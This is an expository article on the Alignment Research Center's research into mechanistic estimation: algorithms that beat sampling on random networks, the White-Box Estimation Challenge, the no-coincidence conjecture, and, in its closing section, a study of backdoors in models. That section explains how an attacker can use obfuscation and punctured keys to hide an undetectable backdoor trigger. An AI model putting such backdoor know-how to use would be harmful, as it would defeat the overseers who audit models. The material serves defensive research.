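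ARC also cites a principle from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If someone knows that a random procedure would do better than a particular fixed one, they should be able to use that knowledge to design a fixed procedure that does better than both. ARC therefore infers that if an estimator is given an explanation and still performs worse than sampling, the explanation is incomplete.

### Explanations that the estimator has to trust

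The principle does not require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. ARC defends this with a case in which checking would take too long. Suppose that every setting of the weights gives an unrelated random function, and that someone has picked the setting whose average output is furthest from one half. If the weights take up 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions to pick from, and the most extreme will be about 37 standard deviations from the expected average. The function has no internal structure that could account for this, so the explanation can only be a statement that someone chose an extreme function, which the estimator has to accept without checking.

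ARC could require explanations that the estimator can verify, but this would multiply the time the estimator needs by the length of the weights, which is infeasible for a network with a trillion weights. ARC is comfortable with unverified explanations, especially in a version of the principle where a second algorithm builds the explanation by monitoring the network's training.

Still, allowing an explanation to assert unexplained facts brings it closer to simply giving the answer. The random contexts and the length limit restrict how much of the answer it can give away, but they don't determine which assertions are legitimate, and ARC again relies on judgment. In ARC's view, an explanation may report a lucky outcome that someone searched for, but not one that merely happened.

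### What would refute the conjecture

The most demanding case of the principle replaces the neural network with a general-purpose computer. The "weights" are then any program, which the computer runs for at most a million steps. ARC points out that an estimator for this case would work for every other architecture, because a program can imitate any network with a fixed amount of extra code. A skeptic can therefore look for counterexamples beyond neural networks, such as in number theory or cryptography.

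An even bolder variant uses random programs and no explanations. It requires the estimator's average error over all programs to shrink toward zero as the estimator gets more time. Each program makes up a fixed share of that average, so the error must shrink toward zero for every program, including the rare ones with intricate structure. The estimator would presumably have to search for that structure on its own.

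To refute the main conjecture, someone would have to find an architecture where, for each mechanistic estimator, some setting of the weights makes the estimator do worse than sampling, no matter what explanation it receives. Nobody can prove anything about every mechanistic estimator while "mechanistic" has no definition. The conjecture also claims only that an explanation exists, so if all attempts to explain a network fail, ARC can reply that nobody has found its explanation yet.

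As it stands, the conjecture can't be refuted by a single counterexample, as Euler's was. Particular cases are easier to test. Once ARC names an architecture, a way of choosing the weights and a computing budget, anyone can compare an algorithm's speed and accuracy with those of sampling. The missing definition doesn't matter if the algorithm never runs the network on an input or samples anything derived from the network. The method that Wu and colleagues published for wide random networks does neither, so its success counts under any reasonable definition of the word.

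Failures are harder to interpret but still informative. If able researchers worked for a long time on a small, fully specified network and sampling still gave better estimates than any they could deduce, it would be hard to believe that a suitable explanation existed. The evidence would be stronger if ARC said beforehand which algorithms it would accept, since ARC made the conjecture and currently also decides what satisfies it.

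In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano endorses a "bold conjecture" that, for all problems, mechanistic estimates improve faster with added computing time than the best empirical method. Empirical methods here include importance sampling and any other clever way of choosing inputs, so a single problem on which one of them stays ahead would count against the conjecture. He also calls ARC's whole program a falsifiable bet, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance the group will find out within 6 to 12 months.

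The small trained networks in AlgZoo are an obvious place to look for that failure. Christiano says that explaining them would be a huge milestone and that ARC can't do it yet. On the part of the program that deals with describing structure, Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand even one nontrivial example, and that it will be "a huge red flag" if ARC still can't produce good examples for simple models of computation.

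## An algorithm that beats sampling on random networks

The Alignment Research Center's best evidence for the conjecture comes from untrained networks, which have random weights. These networks do nothing useful, but every trained network starts out as one. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the center's May 2026 summary, compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the first case, and the next step would be to keep an estimate accurate through each training update. The paper that Wu and colleagues published that month covers part of the first case.

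### The problem

Wu and colleagues study a multilayer perceptron with L hidden layers and width n, meaning that it has n inputs, n outputs and n units in each hidden layer. Every weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation function, which is the fixed function in each layer, is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the average of each output over random inputs, given all the weights.

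This average is different for every network. It would be zero if it were also taken over random weights, because flipping the signs of the last layer's weights flips the sign of the output. But for one particular network with a single hidden layer, the average output is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, and an algorithm has to work out which from the weights. Most mathematical research on wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights, which doesn't help find the average for a particular network. Wu and colleagues use the randomness of the weights only to grade the estimates. They compare each estimate with the true average for that network, square the error, and average the squared errors over many networks.

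### A small network by hand

The calculation relies on the fact that if a ReLU unit's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, its average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units in the first hidden layer. The units receive

u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂,

and they output h₁ = max(0, u₁) and h₂ = max(0, u₂). A single unit in the second layer outputs y = max(0, h₁ − h₂). What is the average of y?

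Both u₁ and u₂ have standard deviation 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. So h₁ and h₂ each average exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Their squares each average 0.5, because ReLU sets half of a symmetric distribution to zero, so each has variance 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

The simplest method, mean propagation, treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. Their difference then has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. If the difference were Gaussian, y would average 0.826/√(2π) = 0.329.

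The true average is 0.178. One reason for the error is that both units depend on x₁. They tend to rise together, so their difference varies less than it would if they were independent. Covariance propagation corrects for this. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is 0.6. A ReLU unit passes on a small change in its input half the time and blocks it the other half, so the method multiplies the covariance by ½ for each unit:

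Cov(h₁, h₂) ≈ ½ × ½ × 0.6 = 0.15.

The variance of the difference falls to 0.682 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382, and the estimate for y falls to 0.247.

| Method | Estimate of y's average |
|---|---|
| Mean propagation | 0.329 |
| Covariance propagation | 0.247 |
| The same with the exact covariance, 0.18 | 0.227 |
| True value | 0.178 |

Even the exact covariance leaves a sizable error, because h₁ − h₂ isn't Gaussian. About 35 percent of the time, u₁ and u₂ are both negative and the difference is exactly 0. This produces a spike at 0 that a Gaussian doesn't have and that means and covariances can't describe.

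These approximations are much more accurate in wide networks. A unit in the second layer adds up hundreds of first-layer outputs with random weights, so by the central limit theorem the sum is close to Gaussian. The covariance between two different units is also much smaller than 0.6, typically around 1/√n for width n, or about 1/16 at width 256. The ½ × ½ shortcut is most accurate when the covariance is small.

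### From covariances to cumulants

To describe what a bell curve leaves out, Wu and colleagues use cumulants, a series of summary statistics. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three deviations from the mean:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z])].

If X, Y and Z are the same variable, their third-order cumulant measures how lopsided its distribution is. A ReLU unit's output is very lopsided, with many zeros and a long tail of positive values. A fourth-order cumulant is the average product of four deviations, minus the part that the covariances account for, which is the sum over three pairings from the problem of multiplying correlated bell-curve variables. For Gaussian variables, every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so the higher cumulants describe how a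 distribution departs from a bell curve.

Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the input, where every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0. It then goes through the network one operation at a time.

Multiplying by weights is easy, because the cumulants of weighted sums are weighted sums of cumulants. If zₐ is the sum of Wₐᵢhᵢ over all the units i, then

κ(zₐ, z_b, z_c) = the sum of Wₐᵢ W_bⱼ W_cₖ κ(hᵢ, hⱼ, hₖ) over all i, j and k.

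This step is exact, though for high orders it takes most of the computing time.

The activation function is harder to handle. For each unit, the algorithm rewrites the function as a series of Hermite polynomials, which are suited to a bell curve with that unit's mean and variance. A formula similar to one in statistical physics then gives the cumulants after the activation function as an infinite sum of products of the cumulants before it. The algorithm keeps only the largest terms and discards nearly all cumulants above a chosen order K. After the last layer, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

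Discarding high-order cumulants is reasonable because they are small in a wide random network. Covariances between different units are around 1/√n, third-order cumulants of three different units are around 1/n, and each further order is smaller by another factor of √n. The exception is a cumulant in which the same unit appears more than once. A unit's variance, for example, doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

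The algorithm handles this exception in two ways. It calculates cumulants that have repeated units separately and more precisely, for instance by finding each variance directly instead of with the shortened sum. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that summarizes the repeated-unit cumulants of the next order. For mean propagation, this number is the average variance in the layer. Wu and colleagues found that without these two steps, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

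The basic approach is older than the algorithm. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU unit in 1999, and ARC described cumulant propagation in 2022. ARC says it found the crucial details only after adopting the goal of beating sampling, which is some evidence that the goal was useful.

| Highest order K | What the algorithm tracks | Values of order K at width 256 | Squared error shrinks as |
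|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means and an average variance | 256 | 1/n |
| 2 | Means and all covariances | 65,536 | 1/n² |
| 3 | Also third-order cumulants | 16.8 million | 1/n³ |
| 4 | Also fourth-order cumulants | 4.3 billion | 1/n⁴ |

Many of these values are duplicates, since the order of the units doesn't matter, but the amount of computation still rises steeply. At width 256, mean propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and covariance propagation about as much as running it 900 times. To make the higher orders practical, Wu and colleagues developed a "factorized" version, which stores the cumulants of order K in a compressed form with about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers instead of nᴷ. It gives the same answers and is faster by a factor proportional to n.

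### The theorem

To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling's 1/ε² runs take time proportional to n²/ε², since each run takes time proportional to n².

Wu and colleagues prove two results about their algorithm. Both fix the number of hidden layers, assume that the activation functions are polynomials, and describe what happens as the width n grows:

- The basic version has an average squared error of at most a constant times ε², and takes time at most a constant times n²/ε². This matches sampling. The target ε may shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
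- If ε² is also at most a constant times 1/n², the factorized version takes time at most a constant times n/ε². This is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

In the proof, K is the smallest integer for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². For a network of width 256 and a target as precise as a million samples, K is 3, because a million lies between 256² (about 66,000) and 256³ (about 17 million). The basic algorithm takes time proportional to nᴷ⁺¹. Because K − 1 would be too small, nᴷ⁻¹ is less than 1/ε², so nᴷ⁺¹ is less than n²/ε². The factorized version reduces the running time by another factor of n.

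The extra condition in the second result means the speedup appears only at fairly high precision. At width 256, 1/n² corresponds to about 66,000 samples, up to the unspecified constant.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a network of any particular width, because its constants could be large and depend on the number of layers. It doesn't strictly cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to almost any activation function people use. The error is averaged over random weights, so the algorithm may do badly on a few networks.

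### What the experiments found

Because of those gaps, the experiments matter as much as the proof. Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They tried each K from 1 to 4 and repeated each test on five random networks. To estimate the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications.

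These are the results for the factorized versions at width 256:

| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with sampling, for the same number of FLOPs |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher than sampling once K reaches 4 |

With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. An improved form of sampling, which spreads the inputs out more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results were similar for two other activation functions, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and tanh (whose output stays between −1 and 1).

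The advantage was much smaller in running time, and often disappeared. The algorithms spent most of their time on a small share of the operations, which the researchers had written in unoptimized code. The FLOP counts also leave out duplicate calculations that a better program would avoid. Wu and colleagues expect more programming work to close the gap between FLOP counts and running time, which is plausible.

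Third-order cumulants were useful for estimating how often an internal value would pass a high threshold. Wu and colleagues used K = 3 for these estimates and compared them with those from several methods that used a similar amount of computation. One method fitted a bell curve to sampled values. It was less accurate, and most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Another also estimated the third cumulant from samples. This helped, but sampling estimated the cumulants less accurately than propagation did. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than the alternatives for probabilities down to roughly two in 100 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

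They also used the estimates to train a "student" network to copy the outputs of a random "teacher" network. Both had four hidden layers, 8 units wide in the student and 16 in the teacher. Training on the loss calculated by covariance propagation worked, but slightly less well than the ordinary method, which estimated the loss at each step from 36 random inputs and took about as much computation. One likely reason is that the student's weights soon stopped being random. Another is that errors in a sampled loss differ at every step and tend to cancel out, whereas errors in a calculated loss can skew the training in the same direction each time.

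### Depth, narrowness and other kinds of weights

The algorithm's most obvious weakness is that its error grows with depth. Each layer adds some error, and later layers carry it forward. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and in their tests it did grow roughly as Lᴷ. When K = 3, doubling the number of layers therefore makes the squared error about eight times larger, and the network has to be twice as wide to compensate. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when depth increases in proportion to width, though Wu and colleagues believe it is possible.

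A second open case is a narrow network with a very small target error. The theorem allows the network to get wider as the target error shrinks. If the width stays fixed, the only way to improve the estimate is to track higher-order terms, and in a narrow network those terms may not be small. In the experiments, increasing K did sometimes make the estimate worse at low widths, especially in deep networks.

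The third is random weights that are not independent Gaussians. In a recurrent network, for example, the same weights apply at every step, so the layers are far from independent. ARC thinks this case will be much harder, because such a network can carry out any computation and interesting structure is far more likely to arise by accident. Solving it might also be a big step toward the general conjecture. In trained networks, too, the usual cumulants may miss what matters most.

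### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

Cumulant propagation belongs to a family that ARC calls deduction–projection estimators, which break a long calculation into steps. After computing each step exactly (the deduction), they replace the result with a simpler approximation (the projection) to keep the calculation manageable. For the small network above, covariance propagation computes how the next layer changes a bell curve, then replaces the result with another bell curve.

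ARC first used this approach to beat sampling on a geometry problem. Each of k random directions in n-dimensional space defines a half-space, made up of all the points on its side of a boundary through the origin. The problem is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all k half-spaces, which is also the probability that all k units of a one-layer ReLU network are active at once. Averaged over random directions, this probability is 1/2ᵏ, but for a particular set it may be higher or lower, depending on how closely the directions align.

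ARC's algorithm takes the half-spaces one at a time:

1. Start with the function that equals 1 everywhere.
2. Multiply it by a function that is 1 inside the next half-space and 0 outside.
3. Replace the product with the closest polynomial of degree d or lower.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other half-spaces, then calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, competing with a million samples requires d = 3. The hard part was finding the best polynomial quickly enough, which ARC did by writing it in terms of Hermite polynomials. The method works when the directions are equally likely to point anywhere, and ARC believes it also works for a few simple departures from this. As of late 2025, ARC had no solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution.

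The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the method to averages of the form

E[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x)],

where c₁ to cₖ are random but known, and the average is over x. In the half-space problem, each c is a direction and F is 1 or 0. In another problem, each c is a clause such as "a or not b or c," and x assigns true or false to every variable. The average is then the share of assignments that satisfy the whole formula. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of their eight combinations, so if the clauses were independent, this share would be (7/8)ᵏ. They aren't independent, because they share variables.

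After the first ten clauses, say, the algorithm has some function g of the assignment, and an exact description of g could be enormous. But g will only be multiplied by the remaining clauses and averaged. The distribution of those clauses is known, so ARC can work out which features of g are likely to affect the final average. The projection step keeps those features and drops the rest by projecting g onto the leading eigenfunctions of a matrix that describes the remaining factors. For half-spaces, this gives the low-degree polynomials above.

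| Random problem | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| Overlap of half-spaces | Matches or beats it, up to logarithmic factors |
| Share of assignments satisfying a three-variable-per-clause formula | Matches or beats it, up to logarithmic factors |
| Permanent of a table of 0s and 1s | Further behind |
| Permanent of a table of +1s and −1s | Matches it trivially |

The last two rows show how much the choice of matrix entries matters. If the entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, any two of the products that make up the permanent are uncorrelated, so an estimator can calculate as many as time allows and count the rest as zero. If the entries are 0s and 1s, the products are correlated, and the problem has a different kind of symmetry that ARC's general framework doesn't quite cover.

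ARC then tried to prove something stronger. Sampling's squared error shrinks only as 1/N, where N is the number of runs, so summing it over every N gives a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose total is finite, which requires improving on sampling by a logarithmic factor. On December 4, 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that they had achieved this for random formulas and for two problems about multiplying large tables of numbers, but that the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the disproof in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI.

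The counterexample is consistent with the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimates to do as well as sampling. It counts against Christiano's bolder claim that mechanistic estimates always improve faster than empirical ones, at least if "faster" means by a logarithmic factor. It is also a useful sign that parts of ARC's program are precise enough to be disproved.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

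While the theory was advancing, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked outsiders to improve on cumulant propagation. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described ARC's methods for random networks as incomplete and said ARC was very confident that people could improve them significantly. ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions.

Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each unit. Only the estimates for the last layer count toward the score. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use language models as much as they liked. ARC wanted to find out how far AI could get on ARC's problems by improving a clearly defined score.

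According to AIcrowd, the score for each network is

mean squared error × the share of the FLOP budget used,

and lower is better. The rules published in June limited the discount for using less computation to one half. An entry that exceeds the budget on a network gets the score for guessing zero everywhere. For plain sampling, using half as many runs doubles the expected error and halves the second factor, so it makes no difference to the score. A better score requires a better method.

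AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks four times deeper than those in the warm-up and an added $50,000 in prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) announced wider, shallower networks and another $100,000 in prizes.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width | FLOP budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
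| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 68 billion |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 272 billion |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 trillion |

In every round, the budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs.

AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which a participant compiled from dozens of entrants' write-ups with help from a language model, gives more detail. Many of the strong entries ran the network on a fixed set of inputs, spread out in a highly symmetrical pattern. One of these entries, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Other entries saved computation by skipping units that almost never became active.

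| Entry | Method | Phase 1 public score, in units of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi | Fixed inputs, corrected with a cumulant calculation | 0.91 |
| kaileh57 | Fixed inputs, skipping inactive units | 0.97 |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed inputs | 1.55 |
| Reference | Plain sampling | 6.47 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Improved cumulant propagation | 16.5 |

None of the first three methods is mechanistic by Winer's rule, since they all generalize from the chosen inputs. Further progress through choosing better inputs will be difficult. The entrant kaileh57 proved that, for an idealized infinitely wide network with 32 layers, no fixed set of the same number of inputs, each with a positive weight in the average, could lower a standard measure of error by more than about 0.02 percent.

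Team Puffi's two entries are the most informative for ARC. The second replaced the fourth-order cumulants with a compressed summary that it rebuilt at each layer. On networks with 32 layers, it had 48 percent less error than ARC's full fourth-order propagation and used about 1/200 of the computation, but its error was still 2.6 times that of plain sampling. The first entry combined sampling with cumulants. It used a cumulant calculation for the first nine layers, where such calculations are still accurate, to estimate how unrepresentative its chosen inputs were. Correcting for this reduced the final error by about 18 percent.

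To test how much better covariance propagation could get, another entrant, trim_qewas, gave the algorithm the exact means and covariances at every layer, which no real program would have. The score was 0.55 in the table's units, which was good but not at the top of the leaderboard. Adding each unit's exact third and fourth cumulants lowered it to about 0.08. So a fairly short list of cumulants contains most of the information an estimator needs, even at a depth of 32 layers, but the list is difficult to calculate accurately through that many layers.

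The scores come from the public leaderboard and warrant some caution. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed to an entry that used varying amounts of computation on the 50 public networks but the same amount on each of the 50 private ones, as if someone had tailored it to the public set. Two other entries had errors far lower than any published technique could explain. They disappeared from the leaderboard in a final rescoring, and jamesrahenry notes that nobody explained how they worked. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation that its FLOP counter couldn't count.

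ARC had written that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. Phase 1 was a fair test on a fully specified problem, and many motivated people with AI assistance didn't find a mechanistic method that could compete. This doesn't refute ARC's expectation, since the contest lasted only weeks and used networks in which cumulant propagation was already known to struggle.

AIcrowd says it changed the shape of the networks for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. If the conjectured error formula is right, the change reduces the squared error of third-order propagation by a factor of about 500. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026, and one entrant wrote that the winners were due on November 15, but ARC and AIcrowd had apparently not published the final results by early December. Even if a mechanistic method wins, the Phase 2 networks are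 much wider than they are deep, and the 32-layer networks of Phase 1 would remain an unsolved problem.

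## Trained networks and the search for their structure

Wu and colleagues proved their theorem for random weights, and the contest used random weights too. In a trained network the weights work together in ways that an estimator built for typical weights does not account for.

An estimator that tracks only means and covariances can be wrong even in a small example. Let a and b be fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let a third unit compute c = a × b. Each of the three averages 0, and any two are independent, so their covariances are also 0. The estimator will therefore put the average of a × b × c at 0, although the product is always 1. Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this case. But if there are 20 units and the last is the product of the other 19, every cumulant that links different units is zero below the 20th order. A layer of 256 units has about 10⁴⁸ cumulants of that order,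 far too many for any computer.

In a wide network, random weights rarely produce such an arrangement, but training might if it lowered the loss. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even on a network with one hidden layer if the weights after that layer are trained. In the worst case, the largest cumulants are high-order ones, so the algorithm could discard them. An estimator for trained networks therefore needs an explanation of their structure, and ARC has to show that a suitable explanation exists and can be found.

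### Outrageous coincidences

The Alignment Research Center draws its confidence that explanations exist from mathematics. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from an essay by the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, who asks why mathematicians believe some statements that nobody has proved, such as that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. Gowers answers that it would be an outrageous coincidence if the digit 3 made up 11 percent. When an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, he argues, there is a reason for it, and nobody has seen any sign of a reason for extra 3s.

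Some apparent coincidences have an explanation. Among the odd primes below 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and only 11 leave a remainder of 1. The first group usually stays ahead as the numbers get larger, because the square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1. Primes and their powers together split about evenly between the two remainders, and the squares take up part of the share for remainder 1, which leaves fewer primes there. Mathematicians understand this reason, but they can prove that the lead persists only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis that go beyond the original one.

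A trained network is a coincidence of this kind, because its loss is far lower than that of almost any random network with the same layout. Training accounts for the low loss, but ARC wants an explanation specific enough to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

### A version that someone could refute

ARC found that other researchers were divided on this intuition and that arguing about it was unproductive, so it proposed a precise conjecture about reversible circuits.

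For a reversible circuit on 3n bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million of the circuit's 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles at random, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. For general n, it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

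Some circuits do have this property. One simply flips every bit, so any input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. That circuit has an obvious structure, and ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that a short piece of advice can point out. More exactly, there is a fast checking program V that receives a circuit and some advice, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some short advice makes V accept;
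- for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

"Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

If V were never allowed to accept a circuit without the property, the advice would be a proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever a logic puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists think this is false. The 99 percent requirement lets V wrongly accept some circuits with partial structure. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. The same calculation now gives it about a 37 percent chance of having the property. V can't distinguish the circuits of this kind that have the property from those that don't, so it has to accept them all. This is allowed because they are rare among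 random circuits.

In ARC's first attempt, the circuits had a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output was always 1. This failed because deep random circuits often have a constant output anyway. V could also do well by running the circuit on a few random inputs and ignoring the advice. In the current version, sampling doesn't help much when n is large, because finding an exception in a typical circuit would take about 2ⁿ tries.

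Nobody has settled the conjecture, and ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. ARC also suspects that if it is true, no one can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because it seems impossible to rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. A refutation might lead ARC to stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change its research direction. A proof would be less informative, because V could in principle use advice that has nothing to do with structure.

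In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a step toward a version of the conjecture about neural networks. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent, so that a strange pattern in the outputs would be a coincidence. Ordinary ReLU networks don't qualify, because the correlation between two initially uncorrelated inputs rises to about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and keeps rising toward 1. Shifting the ReLU function down by about 0.4, so that its average over a bell curve is zero, makes the correlation shrink toward 0 instead. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson showed that among nonlinear activation functions, only those with a zero average have this effect.

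They didn't take a side on the conjecture. They wrote that if it is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure, and if it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

### Noise, structure and compression

Even if every trained network has an explanation, someone has to decide what form that explanation should take. In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer writes that the group's best guess for this form is some kind of compression.

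The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than storing a copy of them.

Any rare, easily described property lowers a network's complexity. Suppose one in every 2⁵⁰ settings of the weights has such a property. A program could go through every possible setting, keep the ones with the property, and print the one at a given place in the list. Specifying that place takes about 50 fewer bits than writing out the weights.

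However, Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish structure from noise. A sequence of coin flips has the highest complexity, even though there is nothing to know about it except that it's random. Sophistication is meant to fix this by splitting a string's description into two parts. The first part is a program that specifies a set of strings. The second part picks out one string from the set and should look like random bits. The sophistication is the length of the shortest program that can serve as the first part.

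| String of a million bits | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Very low | Very low |
| Coin flips | About 1,000,000 | Very low |
| Coin flips, each written twice | About 500,000 | Very low |

In the last row, the first part is a program for "every bit appears twice", and the other 500,000 bits record how the coins landed. For a trained network, the first part would be an explanation that describes an unusual distribution of weights, and the network's actual weights would be a typical draw from it. This would suit ARC's algorithms, which already work for typical draws from some simple distributions.

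Neither measure accounts for running time, which makes both impossible to compute in general and misleading about networks. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would determine all of its weights. By these measures, there is hardly anything in AlphaZero to explain. But anyone given that short program would have to repeat the entire training before learning anything about how the network plays.

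Theorists therefore also define versions with a time limit, which count only programs that finish within a given number of steps. Winer suggests that the explanation of AlphaZero might be a series of programs, starting with the short one that takes as long to run as training did, with each later program longer and faster than the one before.

Researchers outside ARC have been working on the same idea. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues define the structure in a set of data as what an observer with limited computing power can learn from it. On this definition, computation can create structure. For example, the rules of some cellular automata fit in a line or two, but running them produces gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid and that an observer can learn to recognize. Finzi and colleagues estimate the amount of structure from how quickly a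 neural network's loss falls as it trains on the data. This method gives only an amount, while ARC's estimators need the structure itself.

### Code that nobody can analyze

A good language for structure would be of little use if nobody could find the structure in the weights, and cryptography suggests that sometimes nobody can. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits have the same size and behavior, no efficient method can tell their rewritten versions apart. Most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist, and in 2021 three cryptographers showed how to build one from well-studied assumptions.

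Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used obfuscation to study a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which outputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, that gives the wrong output on the trigger but differs from f on at most a small share ε of inputs.
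4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, along with a full description of the function, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random, because if the attacker could pick it, f and f* would be interchangeable and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender nearly always wins if ε is small enough. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the function's outputs and takes a majority vote of their predictions for the given input. The backdoor affects so few inputs that the samples rarely include any of them, so the new models mostly learn the original behavior. If the vote differs from the function's output, the input is probably the trigger. This works when ε is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many different functions are available. For a neural network, the VC dimension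 is similar to the number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can prevent any defender with realistic limits on computing time from doing noticeably better than guessing, even if the defender has the whole circuit and the trigger. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and obfuscates it. Once the trigger is known, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right output everywhere except at the trigger and reveals nothing about the output there. The attacker then writes the wrong output for the trigger into the circuit and obfuscates everything. The proof assumes that obfuscators exist, along with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

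The defender can win easily when the function is a decision tree. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than one chance in a million of ending at a leaf 30 or more steps down. But a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a leaf in f or f* that very few inputs reach. The defender can therefore run the tree once and flag the input if it ends at an unusually deep leaf. This defense is mechanistic in ARC's sense because it depends on how the tree arrived at its output, not on what the tree does with other inputs.

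It doesn't extend easily to other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that only one input triggers, written so that each gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. A defender looking for unusual activity at individual gates would find none. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the backdoor, but the defender has to know which form to use.

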